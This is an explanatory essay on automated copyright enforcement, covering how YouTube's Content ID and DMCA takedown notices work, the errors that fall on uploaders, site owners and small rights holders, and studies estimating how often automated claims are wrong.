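# Automated copyright enforcement and the people its objectives leave out

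## How automated copyright enforcement works and whom it affects

Automated copyright enforcement uses software to find copyrighted material online and then request its removal, block it, or redirect the money it earns. Record labels, film studios and the firms they hire use such software to send takedown notices, which are legal requests to remove material or drop it from search results. Large platforms also run their own systems. The best known is YouTube's Content ID, which compares every new video against files from approved rights holders. It produced 2.5 billion claims in 2025, according to *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (Van der Sar, 2026). Uploaders disputed about half a percent of them, according to *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a draft study that tested Content ID by uploading music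 and recording what happened.

Some claims and notices hit material that the claimant does not own or that the law allows other people to use. Who bears those errors depends on who set up the system and for what purpose. The deployer is whoever runs the system and sets its objective, which here means a platform or a firm that sends notices for studios and labels. The objective is what the deployer tunes the system to achieve, including which errors count against it and how heavily. Third parties are the people who bear the errors but have no say in the objective. In copyright enforcement, they include website owners, audiences, many people who post videos, and quite a few small rights holders whom the system might have protected.

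### Copyright and its limits

Copyright gives the author of a book, song, film or picture the exclusive right to copy, adapt, perform and distribute it. Authors often sell or license these rights, so the rights holder may be a publisher or a record label. Music is more complicated than most material because a soundtrack usually carries two sets of rights, one in the composition and one in the recorded performance. These often have different owners, who can also vary by country. Arnórsson and colleagues explain that a composition generally enters the public domain, where anyone may use it, 70 years after the composer's death, while a US sound recording is typically protected for 95 years from first publication. A new recording of a Beethoven sonata can therefore be under copyright even though the sonata itself is in the public domain.

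Copyright law allows some unlicensed copying of protected works. In the United States the main rule is fair use, which covers purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Courts decide each case by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's potential market. No set number of seconds is always safe to copy. Other countries have narrower or more specific rules, such as "fair dealing" in Britain and the European Union's exceptions for quotation, parody and pastiche. Under all of these rules, whether copying is allowed depends on what the copier did with the material and why.

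### Notice and takedown

In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a compromise between rights holders, who feared that digital copying would feed infringement on a huge scale, and internet companies, which feared liability for whatever their customers did. The Act included a safe harbour, which shields a service that meets certain conditions from damages for its users' infringements. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the range of statutory damages as $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

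To be protected from copyright liability, a service that hosts other people's material must mainly follow a procedure called notice and takedown. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps. A rights holder, or an agent such as a takedown company, sends the service a notice that identifies the work, gives the location of the offending material, and states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorised the use. The service must then remove the material "expeditiously", a term with no fixed deadline, and promptly tell the user who uploaded it. If the user does nothing, the material stays down.

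A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. The service forwards it to whoever sent the original notice and must restore the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless that person reports having filed a lawsuit. Even a plainly mistaken notice can therefore keep material offline for two weeks, and no one rules on whether the use was lawful unless the dispute reaches a court.

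A user who disputes a removal takes a greater legal risk than the sender of the takedown notice. The sender must swear under penalty of perjury to having authority to act for the copyright owner, but needs only a good-faith belief, not sworn under that penalty, that the use is infringing. The user must swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was an error, provide a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. Either side can owe damages for a knowing falsehood.

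A service that wants the safe harbour must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. An uploader who receives several notices can therefore lose their account as well as the videos or files named in them.

A service doesn't have to follow these procedures. It can ignore notices and risk a lawsuit, and its odds in court have looked better since March 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The Court threw out a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated notices. It held that contributory infringement, the main theory in the case, requires intent. The provider must have induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor objected that internet providers now have little reason to follow the DMCA at all. In its commentary *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory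 Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects most services to keep following the procedure anyway, as extra protection. That seems right at least for a platform like YouTube, because *Cox* did not change vicarious liability, a separate doctrine that applies to businesses that profit directly from infringement they could have stopped. A company that sells advertising on videos is more exposed to it than one that charges a flat monthly fee for a connection.

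### Where the software comes in

When lawmakers wrote the procedure in 1998, they could picture a person finding a copy and writing a letter about it. Today specialist firms monitor websites and file-sharing networks for their clients and generate notices in bulk. The music companies in *Cox* relied on more than 163,000 notices from one such firm, MarkMonitor, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). Search engines receive far more, and Google's had processed its five-billionth takedown request by 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*.

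Unlike a host, a search engine does not store the disputed page, so it responds to a notice by removing its link. The page then loses any visitors the link would have brought. The page's owner uploaded nothing to the search engine and may have no account there. The Copyright Office describes the duty to notify as owed to "the user that originally uploaded the material", but it is unclear who that would be when the complaint concerns a search result.

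Content ID replaces the takedown notice with a private arrangement. Arnórsson and colleagues trace it to 2007, when the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion and music labels threatened to follow. The DMCA does not require platforms to scan uploads, though EU law goes further towards filtering. But Content ID gave big rights holders a reason to leave their works on YouTube by letting them earn money from other people's uploads. To get access, a rights holder must own exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that people often upload to YouTube. A little over 7,700 partners had access in late 2023, according to YouTube's *Transparency Report*. Smaller owners can get indirect access by hiring a service provider that already has it, for a fee or a share of the revenue.

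Copyright owners without access to Content ID can use self-service tools. Any copyright owner can submit a takedown notice through YouTube's webform. The Copyright Match Tool looks for copies of a creator's videos, or of videos that YouTube has already removed at the owner's request. The owner reviews each match and chooses whether to leave it, write to the uploader or request removal. Since early 2025, an enterprise version of the tool has served firms that file removal requests in bulk. All of these tools require a person or firm to request a removal, whereas Content ID acts automatically when it finds a match.

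YouTube restricts access to Content ID because, it says, a single bad file in the system can block thousands of videos or take away their advertising income. A false request through the webform affects only one video or a handful. Open access would invite abuse, but restricted access leaves many small rights holders with the weaker tools.

### One upload through Content ID

Take an invented case. A music teacher posts a twelve-minute lesson on songwriting that includes fifteen seconds of a hit record.

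Before a user uploads a video, the record label has already given YouTube a copy of its recording, called a reference file, along with the title, the artist, the countries where the label owns the rights, and what should happen to any video that matches. YouTube turns the recording into a fingerprint, a compact numerical summary of how it sounds, designed to change little when the volume, speed or quality is slightly altered. This technique is a form of perceptual hashing. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021) describes the task of all such matching software as checking whether an image, audio or video has come up before.

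When the teacher uploads her lesson, YouTube computes fingerprints from it and searches for matches. It appears to match music in two stages. In a patent by Google employees, which Arnórsson and colleagues describe, the software looks first for the same recording and, if it finds none, for the same melody. This is how a home-made cover version can receive a claim. One upload can also receive several claims at once, for example from the label for the recording and from a publisher for the song.

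Suppose the software finds the label's recording. The result is a claim, an assertion that the lesson contains the label's work, and the label's preset action takes effect without anyone at the label having watched the lesson. YouTube's *How Content ID works* lists the possible actions:

- block the video, so that nobody can watch it;
- monetise it, which means running advertisements on it for the rights holder's benefit, sometimes with a share for the uploader;
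- track it, which leaves the video alone and gives the rights holder its viewing figures.

The label can choose differently for different countries, so the same lesson might carry advertisements in Canada and be blocked in Germany. YouTube reported that rights holders chose to monetise over 90 percent of claims in the second half of 2022. If the teacher had made a vertical video of between one and three minutes, which YouTube classes as a Short, any active claim would block it whatever the label had chosen, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*.

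When a match is uncertain, the software can queue the possible claim for a person to review, and some partners can manually claim videos that the software missed. According to YouTube's *Transparency Report*, manual claims made up less than half a percent of all claims in late 2023.

The teacher can now leave the claim in place, mute or cut out the fifteen seconds, swap in other music, or in some cases share the revenue. All of these mean accepting the claim. If she believes her excerpt is fair use, she has to challenge the claim instead.

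### Challenging a claim

She can first dispute the claim, but the label decides the dispute. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the label has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it, or request the removal of the video under copyright law. If the label does nothing, the claim expires. YouTube does not intervene, saying that it does not know who licensed what and cannot determine what qualifies as fair use.

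If the label reinstates the claim, the teacher can appeal if her channel is eligible, which may require a one-time verification. The label also decides the appeal, but it has seven days to either drop the claim or file a formal removal request. It can't reinstate the claim again. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* describes a faster option for blocked videos, "Escalate to appeal", which skips the 30-day stage.

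A removal request moves the dispute from YouTube's private system to the DMCA procedure. YouTube uses machine-learning software and staff to check whether the request contains what the law requires and whether it looks abusive. It sometimes also asks the claimant to confirm that they considered fair use, and leaves the video up if it gets no adequate answer. If the request passes, YouTube removes the video and the teacher's channel gets a copyright strike. YouTube's *About copyright removal requests* explains that the label can instead schedule the removal for seven days later, which gives the teacher time to back down and avoid the strike. She cannot file a counter-notice during that week, so she can legally contest the removal only after receiving the strike.

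Strikes make the later stages frightening. After three, YouTube can terminate the account, remove all its videos and bar the uploader from opening new channels, according to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*. Members of YouTube's revenue-sharing programme get seven extra days to resolve the strikes. A strike expires after 90 days if the uploader completes a short course called Copyright School, but the video is not restored.

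The teacher's last option is a counter-notice, which must include her full legal name and physical address. YouTube must share these with the label, though a lawyer or other representative can file in her place. YouTube checks that the counter-notice is complete and clearly explains her right to use the music, and can refuse to forward it. If YouTube forwards it, the label has ten US business days to show that it has taken legal action, according to YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*. That action can be a lawsuit or, if the uploader is based in the United States, a claim before the Copyright Claims Board, a federal small-claims forum. If the label does not show this in time, YouTube restores the video. Only at this stage could a judge or board with no stake in the outcome decide whether using fifteen seconds of music in a lesson was fair use. A claimant who uses every deadline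 can stretch the process to about 58 days (30 days, seven days, a possible further seven, and two working weeks), not counting the time the teacher and YouTube take over their own steps.

The lesson may be earning money during the dispute. If both sides want advertisements on it, YouTube keeps them running and holds the revenue separately until the dispute or appeal is over, then pays the winner. Under YouTube's *Monetisation during Content ID disputes*, if the uploader disputes a claim within five days, YouTube holds all revenue from the first day of the claim. If she disputes it later, YouTube holds only the revenue from the date of the dispute. If the label's claim arrives on 1 March and the teacher disputes it on 20 March, the label gets the revenue from the first nineteen days. If the video gets most of its views in its first fortnight, she could lose most of the money even if she wins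 the dispute.

### Who pays, who decides and who bears the errors

The table lists the parties other than the teacher and the label, along with their usual payments and powers.

| Party | Who pays whom | Power over the settings | Errors that fall on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights holder with Content ID access | Receives advertising revenue from claimed videos; may pay a service provider | Supplies the rights data and chooses to block, monetise or track | Missed copies of its works |
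| Notice-sending firm | Receives fees from rights holders | Tunes its own search and sends the notices | Few, short of a knowing falsehood or an unhappy client |
| Platform or search engine | Sells advertising; a video platform shares revenue with uploaders and rights holders | Sets access, deadlines and, on a platform, the matching | Lawsuits over missed copies; the cost of handling complaints |
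| Advertiser | Pays the platform | None over claims | Few; the advertisement runs whoever gets the money |
| Uploader | Receives a share of advertising revenue, in some cases | None; can edit, dispute or leave | Lost income, blocked videos, strikes |
| Owner of a delisted site | Often has no payment relationship with sender or search engine | None | Lost visitors |
| Rights holder without access | Receives nothing from automatic claims, unless through a paid service provider | None; can file removal requests | Missed copies, and wrong claims on its own uploads |
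| Audience | Watches advertisements or pays a subscription | None | Lawful material that disappears or comes back with pieces cut out |

Uploaders are only partly outsiders, because they have a contract with the platform and some of them earn a living from it. YouTube says it paid creators, artists and media companies more than $50 billion over the three years to June 2022. It depends on uploaders for its videos, so it has a commercial reason to keep them satisfied, and it gives them a way to challenge claims. But they have no say in how the matching works or in what a claimant does with a match. The EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has long criticised Content ID) argues that they can't credibly threaten to leave either, because independent video makers have nowhere else to find an audience of that size. That is probably truer of someone who earns a living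 from long video essays than of someone who posts a wedding video. The owner of a delisted website is a much clearer example of a third party, often having no contract, revenue share or account.

### Three sources of wrong claims

A claim is wrong if the claimant had no right to claim the material or if the uploader used it lawfully. Such a claim can start in three places.

The software can make false matches. The EFF cites a ten-hour video of white noise in which one rights holder claimed less than a second, and which drew five other bad matches. White noise has no melody or words, and one stretch of it sounds much like the next. YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* now requires reference files to be distinct and excludes sound effects and production loops, though the rights holder is responsible for following these rules.

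Automated enforcement can match footage correctly and still produce a wrongful claim if the rights data is wrong. YouTube describes a case in which a news channel supplied a broadcast containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. Content ID found the same footage elsewhere and claimed it for the news channel, which did not own it, against other broadcasters and even NASA. Rights data can also become outdated. Arnórsson and colleagues point out that YouTube does not ask when a copyright expires, so an entry that was correct when the rights holder made it can keep producing claims after the work enters the public domain.

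Automated systems can flag a lawful use even when they match the work correctly and the claimant owns it. In January 2020 New York University's law school posted a panel discussion about how experts judge whether two songs are too similar. The speakers practically had to play parts of the songs to discuss them, and Content ID flagged the video. The school's specialists were sure that the video did not infringe, but by the EFF's account they could not work out whether a failed challenge might cost them the whole channel. The claims eventually disappeared without explanation. Even a paid licence may not prevent a claim, because a fingerprint contains no record of a private deal between a musician and a video maker.

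These sources explain why there are two quite different things to measure. Matching accuracy is how often the system names the right work when it makes a claim. Enforcement accuracy is how often a claim, or the absence of one, agrees with what the law or the platform's own rules allow. For the claims that the system does make, the relation is simple enough to write down:

P(rightful claim) = P(right match) × P(right owner, given the match) × P(no licence or exception, given both)

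Better fingerprinting raises only the first term. Even with perfect matching, the product can fall well short of one, and by how much depends on the rights data and how people are using the music. In tests by Arnórsson and colleagues, the matching was generally accurate, but the claims were often inconsistent with the actual copyright status of the works.

The formula leaves out claims that the system should have made but did not. If someone reposts an independent musician's song and Content ID has no reference file for it, the system finds no match and makes no claim that anyone could dispute, but the musician still loses the revenue.

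## Three views of the record

Some uploaders lose a video's income to a wrong claim, and some musicians have songs copied without any claim being made. Both groups can call Content ID a failure, but they want opposite changes. YouTube regards both kinds of case as exceptions. Most of the public argument about automated copyright enforcement is among these three positions, and many of its best-known numbers come from parties with a stake in the outcome.

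### The system works

YouTube says in *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) that its copyright tools balance "the needs of creators, rightsholders, and viewers". The case for automation starts with scale, since people upload more than 500 hours of video to the site every minute, according to Arnórsson and colleagues. Watching all of it once would take 30,000 people at any given time, or a staff of about 126,000 working forty-hour weeks. They would also have to recognise any work in the Content ID database, which already held more than 50 million reference files when Google described it to the US Copyright Office, nearly a decade after the system began. In *Out of Tune*, an early summary of upload tests that found much to criticise, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert still accept that platforms of this size need automated enforcement.

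Supporters compare Content ID with notice and takedown on its own, where a rights holder has to find each copy and can only ask for its removal. Content ID finds the copies and offers a way to earn money from them. Rights holders chose to monetise more than 90 percent of claims in 2025, Van der Sar reports, a choice Google calls "leave-up-and-get-paid". By 2016 YouTube had paid rights holders more than $2 billion through Content ID. YouTube put the total above $9 billion by December 2022, and it passed $12 billion by December 2024. These sums cover only advertising on claimed videos. YouTube also publishes much larger payment figures, such as $8 billion to the music industry in the 12 months to June 2025, but that figure includes subscriptions, according to YouTube's *$8 Billion* (2025).

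In this view, everyone gains from a monetised claim, because the fan's video stays up, viewers can watch it, and the label gets paid. YouTube's *Setting the Record Straight*, a 2016 reply to critics in the music business, gives the example of a joke video of an interview with the actor Ben Affleck, which helped push Simon and Garfunkel's "Sound of Silence" into the top ten of a rock chart fifty years after the song came out. A label that could only remove such videos would lose the income and the publicity.

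YouTube also points out that uploaders rarely dispute claims. They disputed 0.54 percent of automated claims and 1.13 percent of manual ones in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, so automated claims do better on this measure. Uploaders usually win the disputes they file, which YouTube calls "real recourse".

YouTube also defends limiting Content ID to a small number of users. In 2025, 4,454 rights holders actively used it, and they accounted for 99.48 percent of all copyright actions on the site. To justify the limit, YouTube points to abuse of its webform, which is open to everyone. It judged more than 6 percent of webform removal requests in 2025 to be likely false assertions of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. Typical offenders, according to YouTube, include impersonators, businesses attacking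 a competitor, people trying to remove criticism, and "backdaters", who pretend to have made something first so that they can remove another person's video. If the same people had access to Content ID, they could do far more damage with a single reference file.

YouTube worries about incompetent use of Content ID as well as malicious use. Katherine Oyama, YouTube's global director of business policy, told US senators in her written answers, *Questions for The Record*, that running the system takes a high level of investment, and that a partner without it could harm other owners and lawful speech. She added that the approved partners represent several hundred thousand artists and creators, which means many small owners get some protection through them.

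YouTube acknowledges that the system makes mistakes. Oyama told the senators that no matching technology is completely accurate and that none can apply the four-factor fair use test. Besides the NASA and white-noise cases, she listed wrong claims against public-interest journalism and popular creators' original videos. YouTube employs a team to look for bad reference files, and removing a file releases every claim that came from it. The company argues that such errors are rare and fixable, and that the claimant and the uploader are better placed than YouTube to work out who has the right to use what.

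Large rights holders endorse this view mainly by using the system. In 2016, the music industry chose to monetise more than 95 percent of its claims, but it also campaigned against YouTube.

### The system serves those who set it up

In its reply to YouTube's first transparency report, the EFF attributes the low dispute rate to fear. It argues that a video maker hesitates to dispute a claim because the claimant may respond with a takedown notice. A takedown notice brings a strike, and enough strikes close the account. Without the account, she loses the audience she needs for sponsorships and paid memberships. She relies on those because advertising income is unreliable, in part due to Content ID claims that keep diverting it.

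The EFF also interviewed video makers about what they do instead of disputing. Harry Brewis, a video essayist known as hbomberguy, made a two-and-a-half-hour critique of the animated series *RWBY* in 2020. While editing, he uploaded it in twenty-minute pieces to see what would trigger a claim, and every piece passed. When he uploaded the whole video, he got one or two matches. He cut those clips and tried again, but got new matches. The series' owner, Rooster Teeth, had set Content ID to block every match and told people to dispute if they objected. Brewis eventually went through the entire video to keep each clip under five seconds, although fair use law has no five-second rule. This took an extra week and a half, and he paid a lawyer $1,000 to assess the clips.

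Todd Nathanson, who reviews pop songs as Todd in the Shadows, has given up on advertising income. Every one of his videos draws a claim, and he lets the labels collect the money from his reviews of their records. He can afford to because fans pay him directly through Patreon, a membership site, but a reviewer just starting out couldn't. Another claim put advertisements on a video that the film critic Lindsay Ellis had kept free of them because her sponsor's contract ruled out other promotions. The EFF concludes that YouTube has in effect replaced fair use with its own rules, and that it cares more about appeasing large rights holders than about the people who make its videos.

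In *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report: Overblocking is real* (2021), Paul Keller, a researcher at the Institute for Information Law, uses YouTube's own data to estimate the harm. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021 and won 60 percent of those disputes, which means about 2.2 million actions were unjustified. Keller treats this as a minimum because research on takedown notices suggests that few people complain when they lose a lawful upload. He also asks why YouTube lets Content ID partners remove matches without human review but requires everyone else to look at each match first.

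In *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), who teaches intellectual property law at Cambridge, argues that most criticism of upload filters focuses on blocking and overlooks monetisation, which is the usual outcome and the most common way users lose out. If a quotation or parody falls under a copyright exception, the owner of the original has no legal claim to its earnings. A Content ID claim gives the owner those earnings anyway, and the loss is easy to miss because the video stays up.

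His argument extends to videos that do infringe. Suppose a fifteen-minute video has an unlicensed song in the background for one minute, and the video's share of the advertising revenue is $150. Splitting the money by running time (a crude method that he doesn't propose) would give the song's owners $10. Under a Content ID claim they generally take all $150, although the other fourteen minutes are the uploader's own work and may be the only reason people watched. Grosse Ruse-Khan suggests that this is unjust enrichment, the legal term for a gain at someone else's expense without a legal basis. He says platforms and rights holders exploit the "digital labour" of users. YouTube has admitted in a support forum that it is "clearly not ideal" for an owner to get all the revenue for a few seconds of a video, and it makes an exception for some cover versions.

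He also argues that the platform itself may be infringing the uploader's rights. The uploader's video nearly always contains a recording that is itself protected, and exploiting it without a valid licence is arguably infringement. YouTube's terms of service ask uploaders for a broad licence, so his argument depends on that licence being invalid. A French court has struck down a similar blanket licence in Twitter's terms.

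Grosse Ruse-Khan doubts that freedom of contract was ever meant to support a private copyright regime that covers the world and enforces itself instantly, even if users agreed to its rules. He also argues that users cannot easily leave, because the biggest platforms have become essential for reaching an audience. He calls these platforms "functional sovereigns" because they write the rules, carry them out and run the process for challenging them, with the claimant as judge. He expects most uploaders outside the United States to be put off going on to a counter-notice, because they can probably then be sued in California. He grants that monetisation can work as a kind of automatic licensing and that it treats infringing users more gently than removal would, but he objects that nobody checks whether they are infringing.

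### The system catches too little

Record companies complain about the copies that get through. In 2016 Cary Sherman, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), called this "a new form of piracy", which people could practise in plain sight by relying on the DMCA, according to Tubefilter (2016). Universal Music assigned a team to hunt for illegal copies of one album, Taylor Swift's *1989*, and sent 66,000 takedown notices across the web, on top of 114,000 blocks that Content ID made automatically. When Google removes a link from its search results after a notice, another link to the same recording appears, which RIAA (2017) compared to a game of whack-a-mole.

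The labels saw this leakage as part of a larger problem they called the "value gap". According to The Music Network, sites with user uploads had an estimated 900 million users and generated $553 million in revenue, or about 61 cents per user. Streaming services generated over $3.9 billion from 212 million users, or about $18 per user. The labels blamed the law, which they said let YouTube do little about unlicensed music while selling advertisements on it. YouTube answered that comparing free videos with a $10 monthly subscription was like comparing the income from advertisements in a cab with the driver's fares.

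Independent musicians are often in a worse position than the labels, because they don't have access to Content ID, which the labels find inadequate. Maria Schneider, a Grammy-winning musician, applied for it twice and YouTube turned her down both times, according to Marketplace (2022). She later led a class action alleging that YouTube enables mass infringement by reserving the system for the most powerful owners. Schneider (2016) wrote that YouTube runs it "like an exclusive country club". She can report copies by hand, but says this is not enough. The Music Network cites a finding that one in three independent US labels lacks the resources to pursue infringement at all. In upload tests by Arnórsson and colleagues, Content ID flagged about 90 percent of works represented by major labels but only about half of the others.

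Schneider doesn't want a share of the advertising revenue, either. In a later essay, she argues that many small owners want to block copies of their albums, and that YouTube has turned a technology meant to stop infringement into a way of making money from it. The high rate of monetisation is part of her complaint. Grosse Ruse-Khan has more sympathy for uploaders than the record industry does, but sides with her here and calls unequal access to enforcement "selective justice".

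### How both 2016 figures could be true

The argument about accuracy intensified in 2016, when the main record companies' licences with YouTube were about to run out. Frances Moore, head of the international record industry body IFPI, said record companies and publishers estimated that Content ID missed 20 to 40 percent of their recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube’s Content ID fails to spot 20%-40% of music recordings*. YouTube said in *Setting the Record Straight* that software issued 99.5 percent of music claims and handled them "with 99.7 percent accuracy".

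Both could be true, because YouTube was measuring how many claims were correct, while the industry was measuring how many copies of its music Content ID found. Suppose 1,000 uploads contain a label's recordings. Content ID makes 702 claims for the label, of which 700 (99.7%) are correct and two are false matches on other videos. It misses the other 300 copies, or 30%.

- Share of claims that are correct: 700 ÷ 702 = 99.7 percent
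- Share of copies missed: 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30 percent

Engineers call the share of claims that are correct *precision* and the share of copies caught, here 70 percent, *recall*. With a given matching technology, raising one tends to lower the other. Looser matching would catch more copies that uploaders have sped up, cropped or mirrored, but it would also flag works that merely resemble the original. YouTube says it has to keep up with such tricks without losing precision, and it concedes that Content ID misses some altered copies and some very brief uses.

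Many Content ID partners can manually claim copies that the software misses, but in 2016 manual claims made up only 0.5 percent of music claims. Takedown notices accounted for just 2 percent of copyright management on YouTube at the time. At least one of these shares would probably have been much higher if labels had been finding missed copies on anything like the scale they described. But labels can only claim copies they have found, so the low number of manual claims could mean either that the software missed little or that its misses went unnoticed.

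Neither side explained how it calculated its figure. "Their recordings" might mean copies on YouTube or titles in a catalogue, and if it meant titles, the missing ones could have been obscure tracks that hardly anyone uploaded. YouTube did not define accuracy. Both figures are ten years old, and YouTube has changed the software a good deal since then, so they are more useful for understanding the dispute than for judging the system today. Neither figure measures whether the copying was lawful. If Content ID finds a hit song in one of Nathanson's reviews, YouTube can count the claim as accurate and the label can count it as a successful catch, even if the use was lawful.

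### Pirated films in 2025

Newer evidence of missed copies concerns films. Krzysztof Franaszek, founder of the advertising research firm Adalytics, found about 9,000 possible copyright violations on YouTube, with more than 250 million views in total. Grant and Mickle (2025) reported the findings in *YouTube pirates are cashing in on Hollywood’s summer blockbusters*, a *New York Times* investigation, and reviewed more than 100 of the videos. The videos included films still in cinemas, Netflix exclusives and live college football. More than 200,000 people watched a pirated copy of Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* remake in the days after it opened, and YouTube's recommendation software had promoted uploads of this kind on users' homepages.

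According to AdExchanger's *Why Advertisers Can’t Figure Out If They’re Monetizing Illicit Content On YouTube*, many accounts avoided detection by taking a film down within a couple of days or replacing it with something harmless, such as a long recording of someone playing a video game. Sports streams would zoom or blur every few minutes. But weak matching may not fully explain why the videos stayed up. An advertising buyer who had contributed to the research downloaded a pirated video that had been online for days and uploaded it again from his own test account. Content ID immediately flagged it as Viacom's property. The buyer guessed that the rules might be stricter in some countries than in others.

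Larissa Knapp of the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body, said that the studios' anti-piracy work with YouTube once "did work" but that some of it might have "gone off the rails". YouTube's spokesman, Jack Malon, accepted that mistakes occur but dismissed the research as a way to drum up business for Adalytics. He also said that nobody could call the videos illicit without knowing what each rights holder had chosen, since many owners leave copies up and take the advertising money. That objection is fair for the total of 9,000 but less convincing for a film in its opening week. YouTube examined 200 of the videos and would not say how many the owners had allowed, and the major studios didn't answer the newspaper's questions. Franaszek's total shows that well-resourced companies with access to Content ID can still lose control of very valuable works. It can't show what proportion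 of pirated films gets through, because he was looking for violations and not drawing a random sample.

Malon told AdExchanger that neither Adalytics nor YouTube decides what counts as infringement, because "that decision is up to the rightsholder". Few people would mind this principle when the copy is a full-length Disney film, but the EFF objects to it when the copy is a few seconds of *RWBY* in a critical review.

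### Where the views part

YouTube says very few Content ID claims are wrong. Keller counts at least 2.2 million wrong claims in six months, about 0.3 percent of all claims made in that period. Keller and YouTube can agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the system is a success. The record industry would also count as errors the claims that Content ID should have made but didn't.

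Nobody in this argument claims that Content ID can recognise lawful copying today. Oyama said it can't apply the fair use test. The dispute is over whether any software could, and whether a platform should let software act before a person has reviewed the use.

People disagree most about what the low dispute rate means. YouTube takes it as a sign that claims are mostly right, whereas the EFF attributes it to fear and confusion. The rate would not reflect Schneider's problem, because nobody can dispute a claim that was never made.

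They also disagree about the cause. YouTube stresses that technology is limited and that legal questions about ownership and fair use are impossible to settle for billions of videos. The record labels blame a law that they say lets YouTube profit from infringement. Grosse Ruse-Khan argues that companies that profit from monetisation designed the system to produce it, and Schneider likewise holds YouTube responsible for choosing whom to protect. If the technology is at fault, better software should help, and if the law is, legislators could change it. But if the cause is the goals YouTube and its partners chose, a more accurate Content ID could still take all the advertising money from a fifteen-minute video because of one minute of music.

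## How often automated claims and notices are wrong

Measuring how often claims and notices are wrong requires comparing the work each one names with the material it targets. Few researchers have done this at scale, mostly because rights holders and platforms keep the records private. Two teams found other ways to get data. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, read takedown requests that Google had shared with a public archive. Bechtold and colleagues uploaded thousands of videos to YouTube and recorded which ones Content ID claimed. The two studies' best-known figures range from 4 to 70 percent, mainly because they measure different things.

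### Requests to Google's web search

The archive, called Lumen, holds takedown notices that companies submit voluntarily. Urban and colleagues took all 288,675 notices it received between May and October 2013. One notice can list hundreds of links, so they counted the requests to remove individual items, which totaled 108,331,663. They drew 1,826 of these requests at random. Trained law students compared the work named in each request with the page it targeted, and the lead researchers spot-checked the results.

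Of the 108 million requests, 99.8 percent went to Google's web search, and more than 95 percent came from members of a Google programme for high-volume senders with a record of accurate notices. Agents such as specialist firms and trade associations sent about 92 percent of the sampled requests, and software appears to have generated the whole sample. Roughly 70 percent concerned torrent sites and file-search engines, where infringing copies are common. These requests should therefore be among the most accurate automated notices.

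In 4.2 percent of the requests, the targeted material clearly did not match the work. Loose keyword searches explain many of these mismatches. The BPI, the British record industry's trade body, asked Google to delist a copy of the film *The House of Usher* while looking for recordings by the singer Usher. A firm working for HBO was looking for copies of the series *Girls* and targeted an episode of *New Girl*. The same firm complained that the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent" infringed the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*. A few mismatches have no obvious explanation, such as a request about HBO's *Newsroom* that targeted an e-book in Dutch. Content ID compares sound and pictures, so it would not confuse a singer with a film title, and the 4.2 percent figure can't be assumed to apply to it.

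Across the six months, 4.2 percent comes to about 4.5 million requests. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million, because they apply one margin of error, 2.29 percentage points, to every figure. That is wider than it needs to be for a small percentage. The usual 95 percent margin for a share p in a random sample of n is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.042 and n = 1,826, this gives about 0.9 points, or roughly 3.5 to 5.5 million requests.

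Not all of these notices were aimed at lawful material. In one case, the BPI was looking for a song called "Change of Heart" and reported a torrent of a *How I Met Your Mother* episode called "A Change of Heart". The BPI had no right to claim the episode, so the notice was wrong, but the torrent probably infringed someone else's copyright. With so many requests aimed at file-sharing sites, there must have been many cases like this. The number of lawful pages that lost their place in the search results is therefore smaller than 4.5 million, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

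The figure that made headlines was larger. Urban and colleagues judged 28.4 percent of the requests "questionable" for one reason or another:

| Problem | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| The material was hard to locate, usually because the link led to a page listing many works | 10.6% |
| The request had features that count towards fair use | 7.3% |
| The request did not identify any specific work | 4.6% |
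| The material did not match the work | 4.2% |
| The complaint concerned something other than copyright, such as a trademark | 2.3% |

Some requests had more than one problem, so the rows add up to slightly more than the total. Urban and colleagues said that a person should have looked at these requests, but they did not call all of them invalid.

In 26 percent of cases the reviewers could not see the material, because someone had taken it down or the site was no longer live, and they assumed the request was proper unless something suggested otherwise. If the missing pages had contained mismatches as often as the rest, the mismatch rate would have been about 5.7 percent instead of 4.2 percent. That estimate may be too high, since pages that vanish after a complaint are perhaps more likely to have been infringing. Google also withheld duplicate requests and some of those it had rejected, which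 probably kept a number of bad requests out of the archive.

Urban and colleagues also examined how carefully senders checked their work by looking at requests about four large file-sharing sites, including Megaupload, that had closed in 2012. A sender that reviewed its targets should have stopped complaining about these sites. The BPI and its American counterpart soon stopped sending notices about Megaupload, but MarkMonitor, whose notices the record companies later relied on in *Cox*, kept sending them. MarkMonitor and its DtecNet unit together sent more than 57,000 requests about the four closed sites. This suggests that no one at the firm was looking at where the notices went, although delisting a page that no longer exists harms nobody.

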